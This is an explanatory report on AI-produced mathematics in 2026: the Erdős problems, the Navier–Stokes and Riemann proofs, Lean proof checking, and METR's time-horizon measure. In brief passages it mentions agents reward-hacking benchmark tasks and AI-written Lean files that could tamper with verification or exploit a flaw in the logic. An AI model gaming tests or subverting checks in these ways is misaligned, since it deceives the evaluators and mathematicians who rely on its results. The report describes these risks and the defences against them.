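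The proof starts from a standard way of describing a grid, which writes the point (a, b) as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. If a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers factor into primes much as ordinary whole numbers do. For example, 5 equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and (2 + i)² is 3 + 4i, which is the diagonal step of three and four in the finer grid. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries can create many more pairs at distance 1. It used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew these results well but were very surprised that they mattered for distances in the plane.

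OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof, and nine of them commented on it in a companion paper that also gives a streamlined version. Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. OpenAI chose these reviewers, but others have since confirmed the result in Lean and built on it. Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture, that any set of real numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products.

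In August, OpenAI published ten more results, on subjects from sphere packing to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 in computation at the public price of its Sol model. These successes don't show how often the models fail.

### How often a model succeeds

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems that Bloom picked because he considered them both important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

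Epoch also gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. These don't count towards its score, but they raised the number of problems it had solved at least once to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
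| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and failed every attempt at 63 others. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, but the successful ones together cost less than $5,400. A company that reports only its successes and their costs therefore makes this kind of research look much cheaper and more reliable than it is.

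Requiring Lean also lowers the scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct proof that it can't formalise within the budget. Formalising a proof can take a lot of extra work. The original proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long, and the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release earlier that month.

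### The release of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by the unreleased model it had used in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. News reports differed on the number of manuscripts.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three the next day |
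| 706 | "Significant results", according to Understanding AI in November |
| 372 | Families of related results |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of families is therefore the best guide to how many separate problems the release covers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) refers to 372 problems, which is consistent with reports of over 300 solved problems. Understanding AI gives a figure of 706 without explaining it. This is probably another count of manuscripts, perhaps after later withdrawals or mergers, because it is so close to 719.

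If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI published only results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved more problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

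Lean had checked about 42% of the main results after the first withdrawals, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. Mathematicians still have to judge whether even the checked results are new and important.

The three withdrawn manuscripts all depended on an argument with a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says that its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results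 to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, so the share of papers with errors may be higher than three in 722. Experts would need months or years to check the most ambitious claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question in theoretical computer science.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results but released the model's work on only two. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Until other mathematicians can read the proof, the claim deserves little weight.

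### What mathematicians say the models contribute

Literature search is the AI contribution that mathematicians dispute least. In late 2025, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, saw tedious work like this as AI's most immediate use in mathematics. The early Erdős claims support his view, because finding a forgotten proof from decades ago is useful even though it isn't a discovery.

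Models can also pursue long, unpromising calculations that people would abandon. Jacob Tsimerman, who co-wrote the companion paper on unit distances, said that AI can work in difficult territory for longer without being overwhelmed, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes Bloom's similar view that the model combines superhuman patience with knowledge of a vast range of techniques, and often gets its most surprising results on paths that people had dismissed.

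Mathematicians disagree more about whether the models have new ideas. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thinks the unit distance proof shows original and ingenious ones. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to whether it taught mathematicians something new, because it showed that number theory is much more useful for these geometric questions than they had suspected. The individual tools were old, and several experts noted that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. But people also make discoveries by connecting existing fields, and in 80 years nobody had successfully applied these tools to this problem, so it seems fair to call the connection a new idea.

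The models are worse at explaining what they have found. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, though Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

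Some mathematicians now do much of this explaining themselves. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers. He works through the model's argument until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. He says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems over his career, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

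The models may also have started to choose problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI came up with some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can come up with questions it can answer, but mathematicians still have to decide which answers are valuable.

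## How a proof is checked by computer, in the Navier–Stokes and Riemann cases

Almost nobody could check the proofs of the two best-known mathematical results of 2026 by reading them. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is 166 pages long, and several mathematicians found it virtually unreadable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, is 17 million lines of code. Mathematicians believe both results mainly because both proofs exist in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

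### A five-line proof

Lean began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a short example, which proves that if two claims are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
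  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement, and the other lines are its proof. The letters p and q stand for any two claims, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". `intro h` assumes that p and q are both true and names this assumption h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two parts, q and then p. `exact h.right` proves q from the right half of h, and `exact h.left` proves p from the left half. If someone swapped the last two lines, Lean would report an error, because the left half of h proves p where the proof needs q.

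The indented lines are instructions for building a proof. Lean carries them out and produces a complete proof in a much more basic language, in which each step follows one of a few fixed rules. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that proof. In this example, the single command `grind` could replace all four instructions by searching for a proof automatically, and the kernel would check the result in the same way. The check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the instructions, so a language model that often makes mistakes can still produce a reliable proof.

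The method also works for software. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and then proved the translated code correct for every input.

A Lean file can also contain gaps. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean for programmers, starts with the theorem 2 = 2 and puts the word `sorry` where the proof should be, which makes Lean accept the theorem for now. Lean gives a warning but still compiles the file, so anyone checking a long proof has to make sure no `sorry` is left in it.

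Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics that volunteers have built up since 2017. It holds over a million lines, according to the Lean website. A new proof can use a theorem from Mathlib much as a paper cites an earlier paper. If a theorem isn't in Mathlib, someone has to prove it in Lean first, which is why the Lean version of the unit distance proof is so long.

### Four conditions for a checked proof

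A file can compile in Lean without proving what its author claims. On 12 November 2026, the blog of the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, set out four conditions that a checked proof must meet. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them to Alpöge's proof.

The statement in the code has to match the theorem being proved. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. If they type the symbol for "or" where they need "and", they will have stated only that p or p + 2 is prime infinitely often. This follows at once from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice the mistake.

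The code also has to compile without errors, on other people's computers as well as the author's.

The proof must also prove the statement that people have read. In a large project, the final theorem may look right but depend on a symbol that another file has redefined. People checking the proof therefore write the statement in a separate file that they trust and have a program compare it with the project's theorem. Lean's official manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and proofs by AI that may not be trustworthy. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could interfere with the check. Comparator builds the project in an isolated environment, exports the finished proof as plain data and checks that data outside the environment.

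Finally, independent checkers have to accept the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Reviewers can also list the axioms a proof relies on, which are the claims it takes for granted. Lean has three standard axioms, and this check would catch someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth and then proved it in one line.

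### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the fluid has a constant density of 1, they say that

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

and that the fluid can't be compressed. Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity, which is a kind of internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it.

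Engineers use these equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed could become infinite at some point within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a blow-up. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid at a blow-up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that this has no immediate practical consequences.

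In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the solution to each. Proving any one of four statements solves the Navier–Stokes problem. According to statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats at regular intervals in every direction (B). According to statements C and D, some flow with a smooth outside force breaks down in those same two settings.

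The force f has to stay smooth while the speed of the flow grows without limit. A blow-up would otherwise be easy to cause, because you could choose almost any motion that becomes infinitely fast, put it into the equation and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. An f defined this way would normally become infinite too. The large terms in the equation have to cancel so precisely that the remainder, f, is smooth.

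Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, developed a way to approach this by building a flow from an infinite series of smooth layers. By 2023, they had used the method to prove a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough.

With no outside force, f is zero and the other terms have to cancel exactly. A blow-up with a force doesn't show that one can happen without a force, so statements A and C could both be true. But a blow-up without a force in unlimited space would disprove A and prove C, because zero counts as a smooth force.

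### OpenAI's run in September 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on 8 September. In its solution, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Its core spins faster as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI had begun training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, so they set the model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier questions. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem. About 100 agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations with no outside force in roughly 50 hours. The company took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other problems and showed them the Euler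 solution. It later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents did all of that work, they averaged about 13 million tokens each.

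NPR put the cost at $6 million to $10 million, based on the price of OpenAI's most advanced public model. The earlier estimate of $1.6 million used the price of the much cheaper Sol. People at OpenAI decided which versions to try, when to move the agents and which results to pass on, but they didn't supply the proof.

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. On 11 September, the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

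### The dispute over credit and data

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had published several related results. The most important was a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had worked on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year with several AI models, and made their breakthrough on 15 August, according to Scientific American. They also used OpenAI's Codex and kept drafts of their work there.

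Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem, and the unusual approach, after hearing of their progress. He told NPR there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI, or possibly its agents, knew more about their work than the company admitted. But in his public statement he said he wasn't accusing the company of using their drafts, according to Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume*. He also said OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival.

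OpenAI admits that the rumours prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. At first it said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's Codex prompts couldn't have influenced the system, even through training.

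The evidence on the method is ambiguous. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a similar method to the pair's, while its Euler proof is quite different. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found it without seeing anyone's drafts. OpenAI's denial is based on its own investigation, and an outsider would struggle to trace where a model's idea came from. Even if the denial is accurate, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that a problem open for about 90 years was within reach.

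Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the affair raises the wider question of whether scientists can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. The company may be a competitor, as it was here.

Checking a proof in Lean can't establish who deserves credit for it, since a proof is equally valid whoever thought of it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

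### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it online and invited others to sign. The signatories say the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The companies use famous problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians solve problems as a means to understanding.

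More specifically, the medallists object to haste. In the past, mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the solution to a famous problem, and its ideas ended up in textbooks and in other fields. The medallists say in their declaration that companies often announce AI solutions without taking the time to explain the new ideas or credit earlier work, which also raises questions of plagiarism. They accept that AI can speed up research, and say that the outcome for mathematics depends largely on the people who control the technology.

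Tao's signature drew attention because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao now thinks the situation has become much worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on reviewing and publishing new results. Martin Hairer, one of the medallists who signed, joined the group. The group can help with explanation and credit, but it has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

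### A blow-up without an outside force

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's because it would show that a fluid can reach infinite speed through its own motion.

The proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of data needed to check a key step, and the pair hadn't released it with the paper. In a much simpler example, an author can prove that some number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square of exactly 2 by giving those two limits. Anyone can calculate that 1.41² is 1.9881 and 1.42² is 2.0164, so the square must pass through 2 somewhere in between. Without the limits, a reader would have to find them or trust the author.

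The paper says the file will follow. Until it does, nobody else can fully check the result, and there is less reason to believe it than OpenAI's forced blow-up, which has a complete proof in Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

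When s = 2, for example, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. The variable s can also be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum makes sense only if the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1 itself. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

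These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for that range can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million, and the actual error is about 38,000. Computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking them one by one could never prove it.

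### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no ordinary proof in English. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. It also proves a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. For example, it suggested how long the argument's chain of theta lifts should be, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Theta lifts are operations that turn one kind of mathematical object into another.

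Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. He had a reason to praise Claude, since it is his employer's product and the company made its stock market debut that week, but he also had every reason to claim credit for himself. His admission that he didn't fully understand parts of his own proof is therefore fairly convincing.

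Many reports say that a written version of the proof would take more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge has since apologised for that figure and said it was a joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Within hours, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced another proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The draft was unfinished, but Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reported in November that experts were still working through it. If the proof is correct, it may explain the result in a way that people can follow from the start.

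### How other people checked it

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November, the day after he released it. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the certification.

Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted before anyone had a proof. The statement is that if s is a zero of the zeta function, and s is not 1 or any of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because every function in Lean has a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. People therefore had to confirm only this short statement and the definitions it depends on, and the computer could check the 17 million lines of proof.

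Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had also commented on OpenAI's October manuscripts, published a detailed log of his checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the results for several of the checkers.

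| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| con-leche | Accepted the whole proof in about 3 minutes |
| nanoda, written in the language Rust | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps for five of them |

He also confirmed that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

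One remaining worry is that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction, which an AI could exploit to prove anything. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume that set theory is sound, but it is the usual foundation of mathematics, so a flaw in it would undermine far more than the Riemann proof.

By 1 December, people had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a fundamental error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

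The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the result historic but said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". Under those rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if a suitable paper came out in December 2026, the institute couldn't consider an award before December 2028.

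### Shorter proofs and human explanations

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. The shortened proof keeps all five main theorems and has passed independent checks, so at least 99% of the original was unnecessary. Alpöge had written that his code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

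Rubinstein has explained the main argument in 15 steps. It connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, two older subjects in number theory. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 must be zero. Alpöge's proof uses a much more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size to obtain the exponent 1/2.

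On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note that draws on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says the note leaves out the computational detail to show the main idea. There are also two full written versions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

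### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said he was 98% or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct. He was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Almost no mathematician had doubted the hypothesis, so a proof was valuable mainly for its explanation. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told *The New York Times*. He had made the same complaint about Navier–Stokes, where he thought people and AI could have worked together but the companies had turned it into a messy fight.

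Tao was harsher, saying of Alpöge and Claude, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared the approach to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that he has also said the proof will take time to digest and that at least there is a human author to consult.

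A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps of the final argument are important. This knowledge, which Tao calls the penumbra, shapes how they write and teach the result. Tao worries partly that AI proofs come without it. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, a reader of an AI proof has to reconstruct much of this knowledge.

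This can sometimes be quick. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had reduced the argument to half a page. Rubinstein's and Holtz's explanations appeared within two weeks of Alpöge's announcement, so Tao's verdict on the Riemann proof may be premature. But these explanations came from experts who set aside other work to study such a famous theorem, and hundreds of lesser AI results will probably never get that much attention.

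Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited to release the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand, Hindustan Times reports. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Borrowing an image from another mathematician, Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who had found the proof in a library of every possible book, and said he never claimed to have written it in the traditional sense.

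Waiting would have given readers a better paper, but it would also have kept a correct proof from Rubinstein, Holtz and others who could help explain it. After Buckmaster's experience in September, Alpöge also had reason to fear that someone else would publish first.

Some uses of the theorem don't require understanding the proof. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. For a number n, a later version of the test needs at most about 2(ln n)² trials, or roughly 106,000 for a number with 100 digits. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without reading Alpöge's code. Many other published theorems assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an assumption.

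Reusing the method is harder, since someone has to know which parts of the argument would still work in a new setting. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to another family of zeta functions. An independent check confirmed that its code compiles. However, the proof takes three published theorems as extra axioms, so someone still has to verify that the code states them correctly.

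## Measuring progress by the length of task, and where the measure stops

Benchmarks for coding and mathematics usually give the percentage of tasks a model solves. This percentage doesn't show how large a job the model can finish, and it stops being useful once the best models solve nearly every task. METR, which also ran the trials of developer productivity, instead measures each task by how long skilled people take to complete it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

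### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox breaks the method into three steps. Researchers first record how long people take to do a set of tasks, from a few seconds to many hours. They then run a model on the same tasks and estimate its chance of success at each length. The horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%.

The second step uses a logistic curve,

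P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. With natural logarithms, the formula is the same as

chance of success / chance of failure = (h/t)^β

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 1. On a 15-minute task the ratio is 4, so the model succeeds 80% of the time. On a four-hour task the ratio is a quarter, so it succeeds 20% of the time.

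A 60-minute horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model may need only five minutes. The horizon applies only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software engineering with some research, so a model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily do half of all the tasks that take people an hour.

### From 3.5 minutes to more than 16 hours

The first five rows of this table come from revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

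| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
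| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure |

METR corrected its calculation in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the values for 2025 are probably a little high. The correction is small compared with the growth between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, when the horizon increased about 90-fold in under three years.

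In the January revision, METR also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR removed or altered tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or they were easy to reward-hack. If an agent passes a task without doing the work, counting that as a success makes the model's estimated horizon too long.

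The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Because GPT-4 is the older model, these changes make the growth look faster.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
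| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 17 times |

The two figures for 2019 to 2025 are almost the same partly because METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them. The figures for later periods depend heavily on the choice of starting year and tasks. After a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 18 hours at the slowest rate in the last column and to 87 hours at the fastest.

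METR also changed its testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, but o3 scored significantly higher with the old software across the individual tasks, so the choice of software also affects the measure.

### How reliable the estimates are

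METR can measure a model's horizon precisely only if the suite includes enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few to show the limit of its ability, and the upper bound of its interval is 13 times the lower bound. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of the estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Part of the apparent jump from GPT-5.2, whose horizon was half as long, could therefore be measurement noise.

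The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. When it did time people, it averaged only the successful attempts. If six people tried a task, and three finished in four hours while the others gave up after eight, METR would record four hours, although a typical person evidently needs longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to find out how much this matters. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, so are all its horizons, and the doubling time stays the same.

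An error that grows with the length of the task would change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones. METR would then underestimate both recent models' horizons and how fast horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

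The method also assumes that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

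This may explain part of the rapid growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and o1 reached about 40 minutes by December. Most of that rise is in the flat part of Fithian's curve, where a small improvement in a model produces a large increase in its horizon. The later rise from one hour to five is better evidence of a real gain in ability.

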